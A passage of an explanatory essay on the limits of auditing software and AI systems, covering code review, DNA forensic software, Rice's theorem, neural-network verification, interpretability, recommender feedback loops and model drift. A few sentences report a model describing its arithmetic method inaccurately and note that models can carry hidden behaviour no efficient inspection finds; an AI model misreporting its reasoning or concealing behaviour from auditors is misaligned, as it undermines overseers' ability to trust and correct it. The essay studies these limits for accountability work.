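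boyd writes that thousands of top computer scientists worked with the code regularly. But most people who work with a library call it from their own programs without reading it, and at the time OpenSSL had only a handful of maintainers. Heartbleed is better evidence that publishing code does not make people read it than that reading fails. One of its two independent discoverers, Neel Mehta of Google, found it while auditing OpenSSL's source. The other was a Finnish company, Codenomicon, that was working on a testing tool.

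Readers can usually prove that a flaw exists once they find it, but finding none may only mean that they missed it. This matters most when the programmer is trying to hide something. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but secretly miscounts votes or leaks data. They also cite unauthorised code in Juniper's NetScreen security devices, which went undetected for years despite expert review. In TikTok's case, the US government was worried about deliberately hidden behaviour of this kind, whereas Heartbleed was an honest mistake.

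### DNA software in court

Developers have also used complexity as a reason to refuse access. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, prosecutors linked one defendant, Corey Pickett, to a revolver using TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples too small or too mixed for traditional analysis. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code. Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, objected that the code was a trade secret and that reading it would be impractical. The Associated Press (2021) reported his testimony that a few dozen of its roughly 170,000 lines could take hours to decipher. According to the extract from the court's opinion in CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Pickett*, Perlin also estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the code.

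At ten lines an hour, 170,000 lines do take 17,000 hours to review, or eight and a half years of 2,000 working hours. But at that pace TikTok's code would take one person 100,000 years, and Oracle expected to finish reviewing it in three years. At Oracle's pace, TrueAllele would take a little over two hours. The two estimates are based on different kinds of review, and neither is a measure of how long an expert would need to answer a particular question about the program.

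In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the state's appeals court ordered the company to give the defence access to its code under a protective order, which keeps the code from competitors. The judges cited earlier cases in which courts had forced disclosure. One involved a breathalyser whose code turned out to contain significant errors, and another involved the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner.

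FST is the better documented case. For more than five years, the medical examiner's office refused to let defence experts see the code, until a federal judge ordered it to give them access in 2016. The experts found a function that discarded some of the evidence. The office had never disclosed this function to the state commission that approved the software. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) then measured what the function did.

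FST reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. It calculates a ratio for each of 15 locations on the genome and multiplies them:

$$LR = LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_{15}$$

The hidden function skipped a location if the frequencies of the genetic variants found there added up to at least 97% in any of four reference populations. Suppose three locations give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1. Their product is 5, which the medical examiner's office would describe as "limited" support for the prosecution. If the function skips the third location, which favours the suspect, the result is 50 and the description becomes "moderate".

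Matthews and colleagues ran FST with and without the function on the 439 DNA mixtures that the office had used to validate the program. The function dropped data from 104 of them (23.7%). It changed the verbal description in 36 of 1,245 comparisons (2.9%) between mixtures and people who had contributed to them. They also compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, and found many cases in which the function discarded information that would have helped an innocent suspect. They saw no sign that anyone had meant to disadvantage defendants, and the function looked like a careless fix for another bug.

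The experts had to read the code to discover the function, but Matthews and colleagues had to run it to find out how much it mattered. The New Jersey court described FST as unreliable and said it had been used in thousands of prosecutions. Matthews and colleagues put the number at about 1,350 investigations, and their results suggest that in most of those the function would not have changed the description.

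Makers of DNA software dispute the lesson the court drew. According to a legal brief on the website of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, testing rather than code review uncovered the problems in FST and in a rival program, STRmix. STRmix (2021) also complained that briefs in the Pickett case contained incorrect information about it. These companies have an interest in keeping their code private, but Nathan Adams, who co-wrote the FST study, also had a stake as Pickett's expert witness. For FST at least, the published account of how the experts found the function is specific, and anyone can check it against the code, which the judge later made public.

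### What AI readers change

All these estimates of reading time are for people using conventional tools, and they are now out of date. The researchers who audited X's code, for instance, used Claude models to help them.

AI systems are also good at finding the kind of flaw that people overlooked in OpenSSL. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair security flaws. The entries analysed 54 million lines of code and found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, plus 18 that were already in the code. In January 2026 OpenSSL's maintainers fixed twelve vulnerabilities at once, all found by the security company AISLE with an AI system. Some had been in the code since the 1990s. As of late 2026, AI agents find old flaws so quickly that getting someone to confirm and fix them often takes longer.

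An operator can therefore no longer claim convincingly that its program is too long to examine. Perlin's estimate that reading the code would take eight and a half years was never a good reason to deny access, and today a defence expert could have an AI system map all 170,000 lines before choosing which to read closely.

There are still limits to what such a reader can establish. Security flaws are easier to look for because an AI system can often prove it has found one by making the program crash or leak data. A recommender doesn't crash when it favours one political party, so somebody has to define favouritism before an AI system can look for it. An AI system could also find every line of TikTok's heating feature without learning which videos employees intend to boost. Finding no problems doesn't prove that the code has none, and a dishonest programmer can use the same AI systems to check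 whether a hidden function is likely to escape notice.

### Rice's theorem

Some questions about programs would remain unanswerable even if reading code took no time or effort. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not on how the program is written. The theorem covers every such property that some programs have and others lack.

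The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program *H* that can take any program and any input and always tell correctly whether the program will finish.
2. Use *H* to write a second program, *D*. When *D* receives the text of a program, it uses *H* to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the prediction is that it would finish, *D* runs forever. If the prediction is that it would run forever, *D* stops.
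3. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* predicts that *D* will finish, *D* runs forever. If *H* predicts that *D* will run forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to questions that seem unrelated to stopping. Suppose the welfare office had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever put a household on the investigators' list. To find out whether program *P* finishes on input *x*, someone could write a program *Q* that runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and then puts household number 1 on the list.

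If *P* finishes, *Q* goes on to list a household. If *P* runs forever, *Q* never reaches its second instruction and lists nobody. So the checker's result for *Q* would show whether *P* finishes. Since this would work for any *P* and any *x*, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the company cannot have built the checker.

The same trick works for other properties. The second instruction only has to make *Q* behave like some program that has the property. If a program that runs forever without producing anything has the property, *Q* should instead behave like a program that lacks it.

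### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the fraud score. Each late form adds *w* to the score, so if *w* is not negative, another late form can never lower a household's score. This proof covers all 100,000 households and any that apply in future, which no amount of testing could do.

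The theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether any instruction fetches a claimant's nationality. If there is such an instruction, no general method can always determine whether it will ever run, but an auditor can ask the programmers to remove it.

A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes giving no answer. For example, many programming languages have tools that accept a program only if they can show it is free of a certain kind of error, so they also reject some harmless programs. Kroll and colleagues note that some languages make the mistake behind Heartbleed impossible. OpenSSL is written in C, which allows that mistake.

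Programmers can go further and write a program together with a computer-checkable proof that it meets its specification, an exact description of what the program must do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 200,000 lines and some 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which greatly reduces the human work required. Such a proof still depends on its assumptions, which for seL4 included that the hardware worked correctly.

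Kroll and colleagues conclude that observers can never be certain a system has a property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This claim is stronger than Rice's theorem implies. The result about late forms holds even though nobody designed the fraud score with proof in mind. The conclusion is still sound practical advice, because large programs not written for verification are usually very hard to verify afterwards.

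Auditors who cannot get a full proof can combine reading the code with testing the program. If the code shows that the program treats all households that have moved more than three times identically, a test with four moves also shows how it treats households with five or fifty. Kroll and colleagues recommend this combination because auditors can use the code to rule out redundant tests, then run the rest to see what the program does.

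Proving that a program is acceptable requires a precise definition of "acceptable". Kroll and colleagues point out that laws are often vague on purpose. A programmer can prove that the fraud score ignores nationality, but nobody can prove that it treats tenants fairly until the office or a court decides what fair treatment means.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Machine learning creates a different difficulty. The program that trains a model can be short and clear, because it repeats the same kind of small adjustment to the model's weights. A good programmer can understand every instruction, and even prove that the program carries them out correctly, without knowing what rule the finished model will apply.

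A model's weights are fairly easy to interpret when the model is a single weighted sum, but not when it is a neural network, which consists of many small units. A common type of unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Later units take the results of earlier ones as inputs.

A network with only two such units can already be confusing. Let *m* be the number of times a household has moved and *f* the number of forms it returned late, and suppose that training has produced this score:

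$$s = \max(0,\, m - f) + \max(0,\, f - m)$$

A household with three moves and no late forms scores 3, and one with three moves and three late forms scores 0. Another move would raise either score by 1, but it would lower the score of a household with one move and three late forms from 2 to 1. Whether moving house counts against a claimant therefore depends on how many moves and late forms the household already has, and a reader can't find this out by looking at any single weight. With two units, a reader can work out that the score is the difference between *m* and *f*. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can simplify them like this by hand.

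A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output and then stops, so in principle a computer can check a precisely stated property of it, despite Rice's theorem. But the check can take a very long time. Each unit is either off, when it outputs zero, or on, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. A checker may have to consider a vast number of them.

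Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex*, a 2017 paper, that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. They showed that checking simple properties, such as whether any input within given limits can push the output above a given value, is NP-complete for networks built from these units. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to verify once found, but an efficient method for finding them in every case would also solve a huge range of other problems for which nobody has an efficient method. The welfare office can easily confirm that a particular household gets an absurd score, but it may be extremely hard to show that no household does.

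Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the worst case. Katz and colleagues applied their checker to 45 small networks, each with 300 units, from an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. They proved some safety properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few. Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove narrow properties, for example that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will change its label.

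Formal verification has not come close to giving comparable guarantees for the behaviour of a large language model, both because the model is so large and because nobody can express "gives no harmful advice" as a set of numerical limits. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a simpler model. Kroll and colleagues observe that deploying a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision, and such a system may be unnecessary for a fraud score with a few dozen inputs.

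### What researchers can recover from weights

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it arrives at its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to answer particular prompts. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity representing Texas before the model answered Austin. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. The experiment is convincing because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they predicted.

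The same study showed why auditors should not simply rely on a model's explanation of how it works. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the total and another to get the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model was doing, and each success explained the model's behaviour on only one prompt. In the same month, researchers at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can name. The technique was worse than a much simpler statistical method at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

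Other researchers look for broad patterns instead of individual steps. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues described the "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how far the model has drifted from its usual assistant persona. They found it in three openly released models, and limiting the drift made harmful answers less common. An operator could monitor a measure like this without understanding the rest of the model, but would only detect problems that involve that kind of drift.

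It may also be possible to train models that are easier to read, much as programmers can write programs that are easier to prove correct. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had few connections. They could isolate the complete mechanism for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

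These methods make a model's weights valuable to an auditor. If the welfare office used a neural network for its fraud score, an auditor might find that one household's high score came mostly from its postcode, and could confirm this by changing the postcode and running the model again. It would be much harder to show that the network doesn't use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity for any household. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

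## Behaviour that depends on inputs and users

A system's behaviour depends on its inputs as well as its program, so the third premise, that the program alone determines behaviour, is false. Suppose the welfare office publishes everything about its fraud score and the public understands it: each move adds 0.2, each late form adds 0.5, and a score above 1 leads to a visit. Then the city demolishes a housing estate and 3,000 households have to move. A family with two earlier moves and one late form goes from 0.9 to 1.1 and gets a visit, although the program has not changed.

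A fixed program can receive different inputs, but the same facts always produce the same score. A personalised program also stores each user's history, so two people who open X at the same moment see different posts. In a feedback loop, a program's outputs affect its later inputs.

The fraud score would contain a feedback loop if the office added 0.6 for each earlier investigation. A household with three recent moves and one late form scores 1.1, so an investigator visits and finds nothing wrong. The next year the late form no longer counts but the visit does, so the household scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and gets another visit. By the third year the moves are too old to count, but the two visits alone add up to 1.2. The office will now investigate this household every year, even if it files every form on time. A neighbour with the same three moves and no late form scores 0.6 and never gets a visit.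 A careful reader of the code could spot this loop, but would need the office's records to know which households are in it.

### Too many combinations to test

An auditor who can't work out a program's behaviour by reading it can test every possible input only if there are few enough of them. A program that takes 30 yes/no facts about a household has 2³⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.07 billion. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take about twelve days. With 60 yes/no facts, there are 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and testing them would take some 36 million years. A computer a million times faster would cut this to 36 years, but another 20 facts would bring it back to roughly 36 million.

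Programs with a simple structure don't need this treatment. If the score is a weighted sum of yes/no facts, anyone can find the highest possible score by adding up the positive weights. The number of combinations matters when facts interact, as they did in the two-unit network, where another move could raise one household's score and lower another's. Such a program may treat a rare combination of facts quite differently from all the combinations an auditor has tried, so the audit's result depends heavily on how the auditor chooses a sample.

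### The user's history as an input

In a personalised program, the number of possible inputs grows as people use it. If a user either finishes or skips each video, an hour's worth of 60 one-minute videos produces 2⁶⁰ possible histories, which is too many to test exhaustively.

An experiment on Twitter gives some idea of how much an account's early history can matter. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* tracked neutral automated accounts, called drifters, that began by following news sources with different political leanings. Drifters that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning sources tended to move towards the centre, where they saw more conservative content and began to spread it. Twitter's ranking may not have caused this, since the accounts a drifter follows also determine what it can see.

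*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined Twitter's ranking using real people's accounts. For 51 participants on the far left, Twitter amplified the messages of far-left friends by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5% to 42.6%). The estimate for their right-leaning friends was −11.2%, but the interval included zero. Participants nearer the centre-left also saw more of the friends who agreed with them. The samples were small, but they suggest that how much Twitter amplified an account depended partly on the viewer.

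Users have difficulty noticing any of this. Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, compares a personalised feed with a car. A driver whose engine won't start knows the car has failed, even without understanding engines, but a user whose profile is inaccurate still gets a full feed and cannot see what a better one would have contained.

### A public rule with an unpredictable result

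A feedback loop can make results unpredictable even when the rule is trivial. The Pólya urn, which bears the name of the mathematician George Pólya, can serve as a toy recommender:

1. Put one cooking video and one football video in an urn.
2. Draw a video at random and show it to the user.
3. Put it back, add another video on the same topic, and return to step 2.

If the first video is about cooking, the urn holds two cooking videos and one football video, so the next video is about cooking with probability 2/3. The chance of two cooking videos in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two football videos is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

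The same pattern holds for any number of videos. Consider one particular sequence of *n* videos, of which *k* are about cooking. To find its probability, multiply the chances of the individual draws. The denominators are 2, 3, and so on up to *n* + 1, because the urn gains one video each time. The numerators are 1, 2, ..., *k* for the cooking videos and 1, 2, ..., *n* − *k* for the football videos, in whatever order they come. The probability of the sequence is therefore

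$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) sequences with *k* cooking videos, so the probability of getting *k* cooking videos in any order is

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!} \times \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

This does not depend on *k*. After 1,000 videos, a user is exactly as likely to have seen 10 about cooking as 500. The share of cooking videos in each user's feed eventually settles, because one more video hardly changes the proportions in an urn that already holds a thousand, but the value it settles at is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

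In the long run, about half of all users will have one topic filling more than three quarters of their feed, and for one user in five it will fill more than 90%. The topic that appears first has a 75% chance of eventually filling more than half of the feed. Yet the rule treats the topics identically, and an auditor who averaged over a million users would find almost equal amounts of cooking and football.

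Here, the code was enough to calculate the exact odds of every outcome. To find out which feed a particular user has, though, an auditor needs the record of what the program showed that user.

Users in this toy model have no preferences. Suppose instead that a user watches 60% of the cooking videos they are shown and 50% of the football videos, and that the program adds a video to the urn only when the user watches the one shown. The number of cooking videos then grows by a larger percentage on average, so football's share of the urn shrinks towards zero, though this can take a very large number of videos. A mild preference eventually produces a feed of almost nothing but cooking videos. Real recommenders are more complicated, and many deliberately mix in other topics to prevent this.

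### Twitter's two million chronological feeds

Twitter could measure how its personalised ranking affected political content because it had kept a control group. When it introduced the ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the personalised feed.

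Amplification, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, is the extra reach that content gets compared with some neutral baseline. Huszár and colleagues used the chronological feed as the baseline:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of personalised group reached}}{\text{share of control group reached}} - 1$$

A tweet counted as reaching a user if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the reach. A chronological feed gives a clear point of comparison, though it may not be neutral, since it favours people who post often.

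They applied this measure to tweets posted between 1 April and 15 August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. Canada had the widest gap, with amplification of 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Germany was the only country where the difference was not statistically significant.

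Other findings limit what can be concluded from this. Parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones. Ranking favoured the governing party in Britain but the opposition in Canada. Huszár and colleagues found no statistically significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians, although this is compatible with the main result.

Suppose a party has two politicians. In the control group, each reaches 100 people, with no overlap, so the party reaches 200. In a personalised group of the same size, each reaches 200 people, so each politician's amplification is 100%. If ranking shows both politicians to the same 200 people, the party still reaches 200 and its amplification is 0%. If ranking shows them to different people, the party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100%. Two parties can therefore have different amplification even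 if all their politicians have the same individual amplification.

The study also covered links to American news. With one set of media bias ratings, Twitter amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With another set, Twitter amplified the partisan left noticeably less than other categories, most of which differed little. The result therefore depends partly on which bias ratings are used.

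Feedback complicated the experiment. People with chronological feeds still saw posts their friends had found through ranking, so the groups were never fully separate. Huszár and colleagues expect this made their figures too low. Twitter had also been using differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment kept changing the ranking it measured.

### Why ranking favoured the right

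Most of the researchers worked at Twitter, which had the source code, the model weights and the data. The company still needed an experiment to learn that its ranking favoured the right, and the experiment did not explain why. Twitter called the reason a "significantly more difficult question" because the pattern results from interactions between people and the platform. Gizmodo reported that Rumman Chowdhury, who directed the company's machine-learning ethics team, said "we can't model for that" about what happens when people interact with an algorithm.

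Twitter also argued that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. The two are hard to separate because Twitter's engineers chose to rank posts by the reactions they were likely to get, so the design determines which kinds of interaction bring a politician more reach.

Later research supports the explanation in the Leibniz-HBI comment on X's code that a model trained on reactions will favour angry posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a chronological feed. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. This would help the right if its politicians posted more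 such tweets.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* tested something similar with data from users' feeds after Musk bought Twitter. Right-leaning accounts again reached wider audiences in the ranked feed, probably because they posted more agitating content and received attention from Musk, not because of their politics as such. The evidence is correlational. Agitating content might also explain the earlier result, but Musk's attention as owner cannot, because he did not own Twitter in 2020.

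### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, accused TikTok of breaching it through a feedback loop. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop much like the urn, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this "rabbit hole effect" harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. In its preliminary view, TikTok neither assessed the risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

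*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied some 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". One such video may be harmless, but officials said that watching hundreds or thousands in a row damages people's well-being. A moderator who correctly judged each video on its own would therefore miss the problem.

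The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed are ineffective. The button loses its effect, according to a Commission passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want.

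TikTok rejected the findings in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). It called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate", said they misrepresented the platform's architecture, and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

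Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right about the strength of the effect, because the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. But *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that TikTok itself acknowledged two risks in its 2025 risk assessment. Recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and repeatedly watching permitted videos may harm them.

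According to Isola, that assessment contains little about what TikTok shows users after they watch a first video on such a subject, or how often similar videos follow. It also doesn't specify how much repetition the dispersion system allows. TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk by citing removals of videos that break its rules, but dispersion is for videos that don't break them.

One official told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is believable for testing whether the feed becomes repetitive, because investigators can watch what it shows. Code and ranking weights could still help settle the narrower dispute over whether viewing time outweighs the "not interested" button.

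### When the missing item is data

Dependence on inputs is ordinary. A tax calculator's result depends on the income someone types in, and the calculator can still be audited. An auditor who has the program and a representative set of inputs can answer many questions by running it. Sixty yes-or-no facts about a household allow 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations, but the welfare office has only 100,000 households. At 1,000 tests a second, the auditor could score every household in 100 seconds and then compare tenants with homeowners. The researchers who studied New York's DNA software did something similar when they ran it on 439 existing mixtures.

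Mittelstadt agrees with Sandvig and colleagues that some bias appears only when an algorithm processes particular data. For a fixed program, this is mainly a reason to request the data along with the code.

Suitable data is harder to get for a personalised program, because the inputs include people's histories. Twitter offered other researchers aggregated data from its political study, but said it would be extremely difficult to share the raw data without compromising privacy.

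Even complete records may not be enough to audit a system with a feedback loop. TikTok's records can show how a user reacted to the videos in their feed, but not how they would have reacted to the videos a different rule would have chosen. An auditor can simulate those reactions, but the result then depends on how the simulated users are assumed to behave. In the urn model, the feeds of users who watched everything ended up ranging over every possible mixture of topics, while users with a mild preference for cooking gradually stopped seeing football altogether.

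An experiment on real users removes the need to guess how they will react, and TikTok appears to have run one. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which revealed that the company had left a control group of about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content related to sadness and suicide. A single death cannot establish what the changes would have done, but comparing the control group's feeds with other users' could show how much the changes reduced repetition, which is at the centre of the dispute between TikTok and the Commission.

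## Change over time: how long an audit stays true

An audit describes how a system behaved when the auditors tested it. The fourth premise is that the system still behaves that way when people use it later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the term "temporal validity" for how long an auditor's finding stays true of the thing tested.

Findings from the same audit can expire at different times. Suppose that in January an auditor finds that 3% of tenants get a visit from the welfare office's investigators and that the program never reads a claimant's nationality. If the office raises the threshold for a visit in March, the 3% figure is out of date, but the finding about nationality is still true.

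The office can also retrain the model on newer cases, or run an A/B test in which some households get the old weights and others get the new ones on the same day. An auditor who samples only the first group then learns nothing about the second. But an office that makes its own changes at least knows when it made them.

An operator that rents a language model from a provider may not even know that. Its software sends requests to a model name, and the provider decides which system handles them. Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves the model, for example by adding a safety filter or changing the default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model, or withdraws the model.

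Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. As Facchini recounts, they found large differences between the two dates in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. They did not examine how such changes affect an audit that someone has already relied on.

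### A startup pitch sent to five providers

To find out, Facchini built a mock investment tool. A language model reads a pitch for a language-learning product and a short profile of the founder, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name and university vary. The 36 names signal gender and one of six origins. The universities are either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or lower-ranked ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining the names and universities gives 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

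Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025, on six in September 2026, and on six again five weeks later with five additional pitches. The three waves took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

By the second wave, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. The hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to call it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced it would shut it down too.

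### GPT-4.1 a year later

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, with byte-for-byte identical prompts, the difference was €12,966. Facchini reports these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which fell from 0.47 to 0.37 for the elite premium. The premium of 0.30 for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared. The penalties for attending a Chinese or British university shrank by 60% and 79%, respectively.

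A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so differences this large would arise about once in 200 times if the underlying pattern had stayed the same. No single effect changed significantly under a stricter test. That test treats the 36 names as the sample instead of the 5,400 calls, because answers about the same name tend to resemble each other, and it corrects for testing nine effects at once. The p-value for the change in the elite premium is 0.585. Facchini's data therefore support the claim that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but they don't establish that its elite premium fell by a fifth.

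The third wave, run five weeks after the September one, gives some idea of how much GPT-4.1's results vary over a short period. The elite premium was 0.38, and Facchini detected no difference from September in any of the nine effects. The elite premium changed about ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks, but three other effects, including the premium for women, changed by similar amounts over both periods. One repeat is too few to establish how much the model's answers differ from day to day.

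Two other models' elite premiums changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 with the model's name and settings unchanged, and this difference does pass the strict test. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so Facchini considers the model unstable and does not count the drop as drift. Auditors would have to test such a model on several days to establish a baseline for measuring drift.

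Facchini cannot say why GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but a silent replacement of the model would look the same from outside. The 2025 responses also don't include a record of which model produced them, so the only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code that made the calls. Facchini developed the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two waves, so the results can show that the data fit the theory but are not an independent test of it.

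### A bias that outlasted the models

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, even though the set of models changed. In the third wave, it held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch after correction, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini chose the premium because it was large and common enough to track, and does not call it unfair, since an investor might have economic reasons for it.

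The size and form of the premium differed between models. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

The gap in euros was slightly smaller for Mistral's successor than for the original, at €19,691 instead of €24,084. Its bias as measured by *d* still rose from 0.23 to 0.51, because *d* divides the gap by the standard deviation of the offers, which fell from €106,000 to €39,000.

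The overall pattern of effects differed between the original model and its successor for all four providers. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. The other three pairs ran a year apart, so their differences may reflect the passage of time as well as the change of model.

Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias but that the evidence applies only to one model on one date, and suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class. This would help a regulator decide which biases to watch for. It would help an operator less, because an operator needs to know the size of the bias in the model it uses, and the premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the runs.

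### Zero to six months' notice

On 29 October 2026, Facchini collected 43 passages from the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The table compares the notice each company says it gives before retiring a generally available model with the notice it gave for the models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
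| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement in the study |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not recorded |
| Google | None | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

None of these periods covers a year, and both companies that promised six months gave three months. The promises appear in online documentation, which the companies can edit. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and every contract allowed the company to change or discontinue the service. Facchini was the only person who classified the passages, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms that are not public.

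Providers disclose some changes, but not in the model's responses. On 8 October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and recorded this in its changelog. An operator that did not read the changelog would not have noticed, because its software kept working with the old model name. Anthropic documented version drift when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter.

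### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

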